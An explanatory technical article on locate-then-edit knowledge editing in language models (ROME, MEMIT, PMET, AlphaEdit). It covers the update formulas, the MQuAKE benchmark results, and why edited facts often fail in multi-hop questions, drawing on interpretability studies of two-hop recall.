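# Why editing a fact in a language model's weights often leaves multi-hop answers unchanged

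## Edited facts and multi-hop questions

Knowledge editing means changing a fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. Facts go out of date quickly, and retraining a whole model to correct one of them is usually too expensive to be practical. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights that seem to hold the fact and rewrite them, usually with a closed-form formula. The classic example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Several of the same researchers extended it into MEMIT, which can write large numbers of facts at once.

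An edited model usually gives the new fact when a user asks for it directly, but when that fact is one step in answering a longer question, the model often gives the answer that was right before the edit.

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Spain, capital, Madrid). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation, which is written (s, r, o → o*). A multi-hop question links several triples, so that the object of one is the subject of the next. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, and the question does not name it.

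### How a transformer processes a prompt

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Models differ in how they split text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 2021 model used in much of the editing research, has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

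Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only in one direction, so that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The other part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward network), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as

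$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. ROME and MEMIT rewrite the matrix W_out.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector h at position i after layer l is

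$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate, and point out that whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

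The order of the layers matters for editing because a layer can use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, but not what later layers add in the same pass. After producing a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again from the first layer to produce the next one.

### Reading a hidden state and testing what it does

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to this vector, as if that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The method takes little compute, but its results are easy to misread. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may have no influence on the final output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in its tests the logit lens produced no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM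 and GPT-Neo.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) copies a hidden state into a different prompt, for instance in place of X in "The capital of X is", and lets the model express the state's content in words. This works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails: the last token of "Alexander the Great" is first decoded as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and only in later layers as Alexander. However, the layers above the insertion point can add knowledge, so a successful reading shows that the model can get from the state to the fact, but not that the state already contained it.

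Researchers test whether a state affects the answer by using activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model completes "The Colosseum is in" while one activation comes from "The Louvre is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching from a working run into a broken one shows which activations suffice to restore an answer, and patching in the opposite direction shows which ones the answer needs. The two results often differ, and one can't be inferred from the other.

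### The capital of Spain

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately false edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. Because the new fact is false, a model that answers "Hartford" after the edit almost certainly didn't learn that answer from its training text. The paper uses three prompts based on this edit.

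| Test | Prompt | Chain after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The capital city of Spain is | Spain → Hartford | Hartford |
| First-hop edit | The mayor of the capital city of Spain is | Spain → Hartford → its mayor | Arulampalam |
| Second-hop edit | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is | Barcelona → Spain → Hartford | Hartford |

In the mayor prompt, the edited fact comes first in the chain. The prompt names Spain, just as the direct prompt does, and the bridge entity is Hartford. The answer is a fact about Hartford that the edit did not change, so the model must have learned it before the edit.

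The Barcelona prompt has the same correct answer as the direct one and differs only in describing Spain instead of naming it. The model therefore has to work out which country is meant before it can use the edited fact. Retrieving a fact about an entity that the prompt does not name is called implicit recall, and edited models tend to fall back on the old fact when a prompt requires it. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the edited model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. *ACE* (2025), a later paper on editing, likewise treats the failure as particularly acute when the edited fact belongs to an implicit entity.

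English word order may cause confusion because the first hop comes at the end of the phrase. In "The country where Barcelona is located", the first hop ends at "located", and the model produces its answer at the prompt's last token, "is". In the mayor prompt, the first hop ends at "Spain", which is also the subject token, the last token in the name of the entity whose fact the edit changes.

### The MQuAKE benchmark

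Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built MQuAKE, the test that most later work on this problem uses. They started from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and kept 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They drew chains of two to four facts from these and discarded any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall when asked for it alone. ChatGPT then wrote three differently worded questions for each remaining chain.

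The edits in the main dataset, MQuAKE-CF, are counterfactual. The researchers replaced the object of one or more facts in a chain with another that fits the relation, then followed the chain to its new end. In one example, the creator of the film *WALL-E* changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow move to Beijing. The question asks in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The edits change the answer from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. The link between Watt and the university is unedited, and the researchers checked that GPT-J knew such links too. A smaller dataset, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, such as a new head of government, with one edit per question.

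The benchmark has three measures. Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model recalls when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of instances in which it recalls every fact in the chain when asked about each separately. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of instances in which it correctly answers at least one of the three wordings of the composed question. The original results for GPT-J, in per cent, were as follows:

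| Dataset and method | Edited facts recalled | Whole chain recalled, fact by fact | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF, no edit | – | 100.0 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| MQuAKE-CF, ROME | 90.8 | 86.7 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| MQuAKE-CF, MEMIT | 97.4 | 94.0 | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| MQuAKE-T, no edit | – | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MQuAKE-T, ROME | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
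| MQuAKE-T, MEMIT | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The rows without an edit give accuracy on the original answers and are the right baseline. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every individual fact but answered only 43.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, so much of the gap from 100 per cent has nothing to do with editing. Editing reduced accuracy further, to about 8 per cent. Missing facts cannot account for this drop, because after a MEMIT edit the model could recall every link in 94.0 per cent of the chains but answered only 8.1 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. So in at least 85.9 per cent of cases, it could recall all the facts but failed to combine them. Accuracy fell similarly for Vicuna-7B, the other model in the study, from 30.0 per cent to 8.4 with ROME and 7.6 with MEMIT.

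These figures come from small, old models, and later researchers found errors in some of the benchmark's instances, but later work still finds the gap. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught new facts to Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning, which means further training, on sentences that state the facts. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time. On two-hop questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one, like the mayor prompt, they scored about 30 per cent, compared with slightly more than half for the unedited models on the original chains.

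Shi also separated these questions from those that end in the newly written object, like the Barcelona prompt. Plain fine-tuning scored 81 to 89 per cent on the latter. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a locate-then-edit method, which did far worse when the edited fact came second. An overall multi-hop score combines the two kinds of question, so it may not show which kind a method fails on. An explanation of why one method fails also may not apply to another.

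### Direct answers and written-out steps

A model can answer a two-hop question directly, or it can write out the intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought. To answer directly, it has to identify the bridge entity and look up the second fact within one pass through its layers. Zhong and colleagues prompted for chain-of-thought with worked examples. In one, the first step is that Plainfield Town Hall is in the United States, and the second is that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C.

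Writing out the steps should, in principle, help an edited model a lot. Once the model has written "Barcelona is located in Spain", "Spain" is part of the text and passes through every layer, starting from the first. The rest of the question is then close to the direct prompt, on which the edit already works. The results in the table partly support this. With written steps, ROME's accuracy rises from 7.6 to 18.1 per cent on MQuAKE-CF and from almost nothing to 11.3 per cent on MQuAKE-T. On two-hop questions alone, it reaches 33.8 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the unedited model.

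Accuracy is still much lower on longer chains, because each additional step is another chance for error. With written steps, ROME answers 9.1 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, and its accuracy falls from 23.8 per cent when one fact in the chain has changed to 2.6 per cent when four have. Editing many facts together also lowers accuracy. MEMIT's score with written steps drops from 12.3 to 1.8 per cent when the edits from 3,000 instances are applied at once.

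GPT-J can answer many of these questions when given the new fact as text. Zhong and colleagues tried MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights unchanged, breaks the question into parts, and checks each provisional answer against a stored list of edits. On MQuAKE-T, GPT-J scored 85.9 per cent with MeLLo, compared with 11.3 per cent with ROME when the model wrote out its steps. GPT-J itself divides up the question, following worked examples in the prompt, so the low score with ROME can't be explained by the questions being too hard for the model.

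Researchers still report results separately for direct answers and answers with written steps. *EngramEdit* (2026) tests a method that keeps updated facts in a dedicated memory component. It applies edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases and queries the model both ways. With written steps, the method is nearly three times as accurate as its strongest competitor. That result gives little indication of whether the model can use an edited fact without writing the steps down, and the old fact is hardest to replace in direct answers.

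## What a rank-one edit changes in the model

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. The change has a short formula, so we can calculate its effect on any input. It acts on inputs similar to the one the subject's name produces, and has little effect on any other route by which the model reaches the same fact.

To edit a fact, a researcher chooses a layer, computes a vector that represents the subject, searches for a second vector that makes the model produce the new object, and changes one of the layer's weight matrices so that it maps the first vector to the second.

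### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model receives the prompt as it stands and predicts Seattle. In the corrupted run the researchers add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt names. In the last run they keep the noise but restore a single hidden state, at one layer and one position, to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that state is the rise in the probability of the correct object o:

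$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. As expected, restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability. The new finding was that a group of middle-layer states at the subject token also influenced the answer. Restoring one of these, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

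The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the subject token, MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In another test, they restored a hidden state while keeping that position's MLP outputs corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept it. The MLP layers in between therefore seem essential for processing the subject.

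Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a vector that encodes a subject and output facts about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact, which is why ROME edits only one. The tracing results support this conjecture less well, because restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect. The researchers had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time to get the figures for MLP layers and attention. There are also exceptions to the average pattern. In "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows", rather than the last token of the name, triggers recall of the manufacturer.

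To check the location, Meng and colleagues tried edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject token and carried over best to new wordings at layer 18, which became the standard choice for that model. For GPT-J the default is layer 6, again based on averaged tracing results, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Later studies dispute that tracing is a good guide to where to edit. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, but some papers don't, so the same layer's number can differ by one between papers.

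### The output matrix as a store of keys and values

The matrix W_out, or W for short, turns the vector of neuron activations, k, into the MLP output, v. The editing papers write vectors as columns, so v = Wk.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which one matrix stores many pairs of vectors. The input k is the key and the output v is the value. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) If the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V are the values that belong to them, the best matrix is the one that minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

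$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

ROME assumes that training left W at this optimum. This is a simplification, since training never fits W to a list of facts. Nobody has such a list, but the method needs only the matrix C = KKᵀ, the uncentered covariance of the keys, which measures how large the keys from ordinary text tend to be along each direction. The researchers estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They included every token in the articles, not just the names of subjects.

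### Computing the key and the target value

For the edit that moves Spain's capital to Hartford, the key k* is the activation vector at the edited layer on the last token of "Spain". This vector varies with the text in front of the name, so ROME averages it over short random texts x that end in the subject s:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

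The texts in this formula need not mention capitals, so the key represents Spain and not the question about it. In "Spain's capital is", for instance, the model processes "Spain" before it reaches "capital". The value has to encode the relation instead.

The target value v* comes from a search by gradient descent. The researchers overwrite the MLP output at the subject token with a trial vector z, see what the model predicts, and adjust z over at most 20 steps to minimise

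$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) + D_{KL}\left(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

The first term falls as the model gives the new object o* a higher probability after the edit prompt p, "The capital of Spain is". The second term compares the edited and unedited models' predictions after a neutral prompt p', "Spain is a", and grows as they diverge. It is meant to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model treats Spain as, but it doesn't always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

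No weights have changed yet. The search finds a vector that, when placed at "Spain", leads the unedited layers above to produce "Hartford" at the end of this particular prompt. The objective doesn't test whether the model can use the vector in a longer chain, or whether the vector resembles what the model would have learned from reading about a Spain whose capital is Hartford.

### The update and its effect on any input

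The new matrix Ŵ should return v* for k* and otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

A Lagrange multiplier Λ, here a vector, takes care of the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

$$\hat{W}C = VK^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

For the old matrix, WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting this equation removes the unknown pairs and leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, it follows that

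$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Putting this into the constraint Ŵk* = v* fixes Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The update is the product of a column vector, Λ, and a row vector, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this distinctive form to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

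To see what the edit does in use, multiply the new matrix by an arbitrary key k:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edited layer returns its old output plus a multiple of one fixed vector, the difference between the new value for Spain and the old one. In this added term, only the multiplier α(k) depends on the input. It equals 1 when k is the subject's key, 0 when k is orthogonal to that key under the inner product defined by C⁻¹, and a number between 0 and 1 when the two partly match. It can also be negative, or exceed 1 when k points in the same direction as the subject's key but is longer.

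The token's position and the prompt's wording influence the edit's effect only by changing k. The same matrix W processes every position, so the edit would act at the last token of a prompt just as it does at "Spain" if a similar key arose there. The edit has no effect on a prompt about Spain that never produces such a key at the edited layer. It also leaves all other matrices unchanged, along with whatever they contribute to the answer "Madrid".

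The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose k* = (1, 1) and keys vary a lot in the first coordinate but little in the second, with C = diag(9, 1). The key (1, 0), which shares only the common direction with k*, has α = 0.1, while (0, 1), which shares only the rare direction, has α = 0.9. Without C⁻¹, both would have α = 0.5. ROME's edit therefore acts most strongly on keys that share the unusual part of the subject's key, which helps keep it from affecting other inputs.

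### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have just two coordinates, and that the two coordinates of a value measure support for "Madrid" and for "Hartford". Take C to be the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹ has no effect, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

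Before the edit, Wk* = (2, 0), which favours Madrid. The difference v* − Wk* is (−2, 2), and α(k) is simply the first coordinate of k. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three keys below all retrieve the same value from the original matrix.

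| Key | Output before the edit | α | Output after the edit | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | Hartford |
| Partly matching: (0.4, 1.2) | (2, 0) | 0.4 | (1.2, 0.8) | Madrid |
| Orthogonal: (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | Madrid |

The old fact was available through all three keys, and the edit replaced it for only one. With the partly matching key, the edit raises the score for "Hartford", but "Madrid" still scores higher. An edit can therefore succeed completely on the prompt that produced k* and leave the old answer unchanged on a prompt that produces a different key.

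Such partial matches also explain why edits sometimes affect other subjects. To measure this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts with test prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new object on 78.9 per cent of these prompts, down from 83.0 per cent before. The new object had the higher probability on 99.9 per cent of the edit prompts and 99.1 per cent of reworded ones. The high score on reworded prompts is weak evidence about multi-hop questions because those prompts still name the subject. For example, one edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and a reworded prompt used to test it is "Gazi University is headquartered in".

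Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from its reverse, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The formula would predict this, since the key in the reversed sentence comes from "Seattle".

### The edit as a gated addition

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe ROME and its relatives in much the same terms. They write the output of the edited MLP layer as

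$$\text{FFN}_{\text{out}}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

where δ(x) is the change that the edit makes and G(x) is a gate. The gate is 1 when x represents the edited entity and 0 otherwise. For ROME the gate is an idealisation, because α varies continuously and nothing switches it fully off for a partial match. It is nevertheless a useful picture of what the method aims for.

On this view, ROME replaces the model's representation of an entity with a modified one and leaves the later layers to compute the answer as usual. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a MEMIT edit that changes the official language of Japan to Korean. At the last token, the target answer's rank rose gradually through the middle and later layers, as in the unedited model, but sooner. Later layers can sometimes derive other facts from the modified representation. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place Liberty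 Island in Scotland, the model described the castle of Edinburgh as part of the island's surroundings. This is a single selected example, and its prompt named Liberty Island, which activated the edit.

### MEMIT: several layers and many facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and damage builds up with repeated edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that ROME worked well for up to 10 edits to GPT-J but deteriorated from 32 onwards. In the same paper, they introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and divides each change among several layers.

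They chose the layers by repeating the test in which MLP outputs stay at their corrupted values. In GPT-J, this greatly changed the effect of hidden states up to about layer 8, so they selected layers 3 to 8.

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z for the residual stream at layer 8, on the subject token, that makes the model predict the new object. The gap to close is z − h, where h is the current state at that point.
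2. Starting at layer 3, the method computes the subject's key at that layer and sets a target for the MLP output: its current output plus a fraction of the gap. The fraction is 1/(8 − l + 1) at layer l, so layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. Each layer ends up contributing roughly the same amount.
3. It updates that layer's output matrix and runs the model again before moving to the next layer, because each change alters the keys further up.

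The update for all the facts in a batch is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes in output wanted for them, and C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects the old pairs more strongly.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, to preserve old pairs while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly. MEMIT counts any misfit as an error to weigh against errors on the old pairs, which is what allows a closed formula for whole batches. The difference is easy to see for a single fact with wanted change r. The formula then reduces to

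$$\Delta k = r\;\frac{k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

This is ROME's α with 1 added to the denominator. Each layer still receives a rank-one change whose effect depends on how closely k resembles k*, but even the subject's own key gets slightly less than the full change. Meng and colleagues suggest that this less exact fit is why MEMIT generalizes to new wordings slightly less well than ROME when there are few edits. With 10,000 edits, however, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases after MEMIT, but in only 50.2 per cent after ROME, which is hardly better than chance.

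### PMET: a more precise target

MEMIT finds its target in the residual stream, which also contains attention outputs and everything earlier layers have added. It then makes the MLP layers produce the whole change. *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this target includes information that does not belong in the MLP layers.

Li and colleagues found that when they optimised the MLP output alone, the search sometimes failed to reach the new object. PMET therefore adjusts the attention and MLP outputs at layer 8 together during the search, then discards the attention adjustment and writes only the MLP part into the weights. Li and colleagues leave attention unedited because, they argue, it holds general patterns for extracting knowledge and few facts of its own. Their results offer some support for this. When they edited the attention weights as well, at 10,000 edits, success on reworded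 prompts rose by 0.7 points but specificity fell by 2.8.

PMET also divides the gap differently, by the square root of 8 − l + 1 at layer l, so layer 3 takes about 41 per cent of the gap instead of 17. This choice affects the balance between strength and side effects more than the refined target does. At 10,000 edits, the square-root rule gave 92.8 per cent success on reworded prompts and 71.4 per cent specificity, while dividing the gap evenly gave 78.4 and 77.3 per cent.

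Neither change affects which inputs trigger the edit, because PMET computes keys and updates the same way MEMIT does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models edited by either method cannot reason with the new facts.

### AlphaEdit: protecting other keys

MEMIT trades off preserving old knowledge against inserting new facts, and the errors accumulate over successive edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by allowing only weight changes that are orthogonal to the preserved keys.

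They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero would mean that no preserved key has any component in that direction. In practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers keep the directions whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01. If the columns of Û are these directions, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects a vector onto the space they span, known as the null space. Multiplying an update by P then gives

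$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the preserved keys keep their old values, up to the small error that the threshold allows. The projection depends only on K₀, so the researchers can compute it once and reuse it for every edit. For a first edit with a single fact, the change that an input k receives is

$$\Delta P k = r\;\frac{k_*^{T}Pk}{1 + k_*^{T}Pk_*}$$

AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's C₀⁻¹ with the projection P, which removes heavily used directions from the update instead of only reducing their weight. This makes a difference over long series of edits. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, GPT-J's specificity was 75.5 per cent with AlphaEdit and 63.6 per cent with MEMIT, and the model still produced nearly all the new facts with either method.

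This protection may make edits less effective for multi-hop questions. The calculation treats every sampled key as knowledge to preserve, including any key through which the model retrieves the old fact by another route. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the orthogonal key (0, 2) would guarantee that it still retrieves "Madrid". Results from Yao and colleagues are compatible with this concern, although they do not isolate the cause. On MQuAKE-CF, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 10.1 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly after AlphaEdit, 11.5 per cent after MEMIT and 17.6 per cent after ROME.

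### The layers and the prompt

All four methods edit the MLP output matrix in the first third of GPT-J's 28 layers. For a single edit, the middle column gives the share of the intended change that an input k receives at each edited layer.

| Method | Share of the change that reaches input k | Layers edited in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k \,/\, k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*$ | 6 |
| MEMIT | $k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k \,/\, (1 + k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k_*)$ | 3–8 |
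| PMET | Same as MEMIT | 3–8 |
| AlphaEdit | $k_*^{T}Pk \,/\, (1 + k_*^{T}Pk_*)$ | 3–8 |

They also all start from a single-hop prompt that names the subject, such as "The capital of Spain is", which Zhang and colleagues single out as a limitation. The key comes from the name "Spain", and the search for the target value rewards only the answer to that prompt. No step uses a phrase such as "the country where Barcelona is located". An edit can affect the answer to the Barcelona question only if the model produces a key close to the one for "Spain" at one of the edited layers.

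## How an unedited model answers a two-hop question

Whether an edit to "Spain" affects the Barcelona question depends on which layers the model uses to identify the country. According to *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which traced this process in six models, the early layers identify the bridge entity (here, Spain) at the last token of the first hop. Attention in the middle layers then carries it to the last token of the prompt, where later layers look up the second fact.

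Their main example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The description of Lennon, "the performer of Imagine", ends with the song's name, so the first hop ends at the token "Imagine". If the Barcelona prompt follows the same pathway, the model forms "Spain" at "located" and finds "Madrid" at "is".

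### Choosing questions that need both hops

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. Its training text may often have mentioned "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, or the model may guess a famous name. Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those the model could answer from a shortened version. For example, a model doesn't need all of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if it also answers Yoko Ono to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". The filter removed 10 to 14 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model.

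Other researchers control for shortcuts more strictly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts that couldn't have appeared in their earlier training text. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. No training text could have contained the answers to these mixed questions, so models do sometimes take both steps internally.

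Biran and colleagues studied two sizes each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they drew two sets of prompts from those that passed the filter. In the correct set, the model answered both the first hop and the full question correctly. In the failed set, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. Each set contained 172 to 656 prompts.

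### Where the bridge entity and the answer appear

To decode the hidden states, the researchers used Patchscopes with a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder for the copied state. They tried every layer as the insertion point, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them gave the right entity. The table shows the results for two 32-layer models. "Layer" is the average first layer at which decoding succeeded.

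| Entity and position | Set | Llama-3-8B: decoded | Layer | Pythia-6.9B: decoded | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, end of first hop | Correct | 46% | 8.9 | 75% | 5.4 |
| Bridge entity, end of first hop | Failed | 46% | 11.9 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Bridge entity, last token | Correct | 37% | 14.3 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Bridge entity, last token | Failed | 25% | 15.3 | 67% | 9.2 |
| Answer, last token | Correct | 74% | 13.5 | 80% | 14.1 |
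| Answer, last token | Failed | 40% | 17.2 | 65% | 13.6 |

In each of the six models, the bridge entity on average appears at the end of the first hop before the answer appears at the last token. This is the main evidence for the order of the two hops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar order in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation by layer 5, and the answer's probability rose at the position of the second relation only after that layer.

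The averages are less clear about the step in between. If the last token first receives the bridge entity and then looks up the second fact, "Lennon" should appear there before "Ono". But in three of the six models, including Llama-3-8B, the answer appears slightly earlier on average than the bridge entity in the correct set. These averages don't confirm the expected order, but they also don't show that the answer came first in any single prompt, because each includes only the cases in which decoding succeeded and the two therefore cover different prompts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers in this way.

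*Hopping Too Late* attributes the failures to the model identifying the bridge entity too late to complete the second hop. Llama-3-8B fits this explanation well, since the bridge entity appears three layers later in failed cases than in successful ones. But the delay is only 0.2 layers in Llama-2-7B, and the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failed cases in Llama-2-13B and Pythia-6.9B, so a late first hop can't be the only cause.

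Biran and colleagues also examined what each layer adds at the last token. For questions the models answered correctly, MLP outputs promoted the predicted word more often than attention outputs did in all six models. In Llama-2-13B, MLP layers did so in 68.5 per cent of cases and attention layers in 28.8 per cent. The MLP contribution first appeared around layer 33 of 40 on average, far above the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

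### How information reaches the last token

Anything the model has computed at "Imagine" must reach the last token through attention. Attention knockout tests whether the answer depends on this connection by cutting it. Attention gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting the score for "Imagine" to −∞ makes its weight zero, so the last token receives nothing directly from that position. Biran and colleagues did this in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

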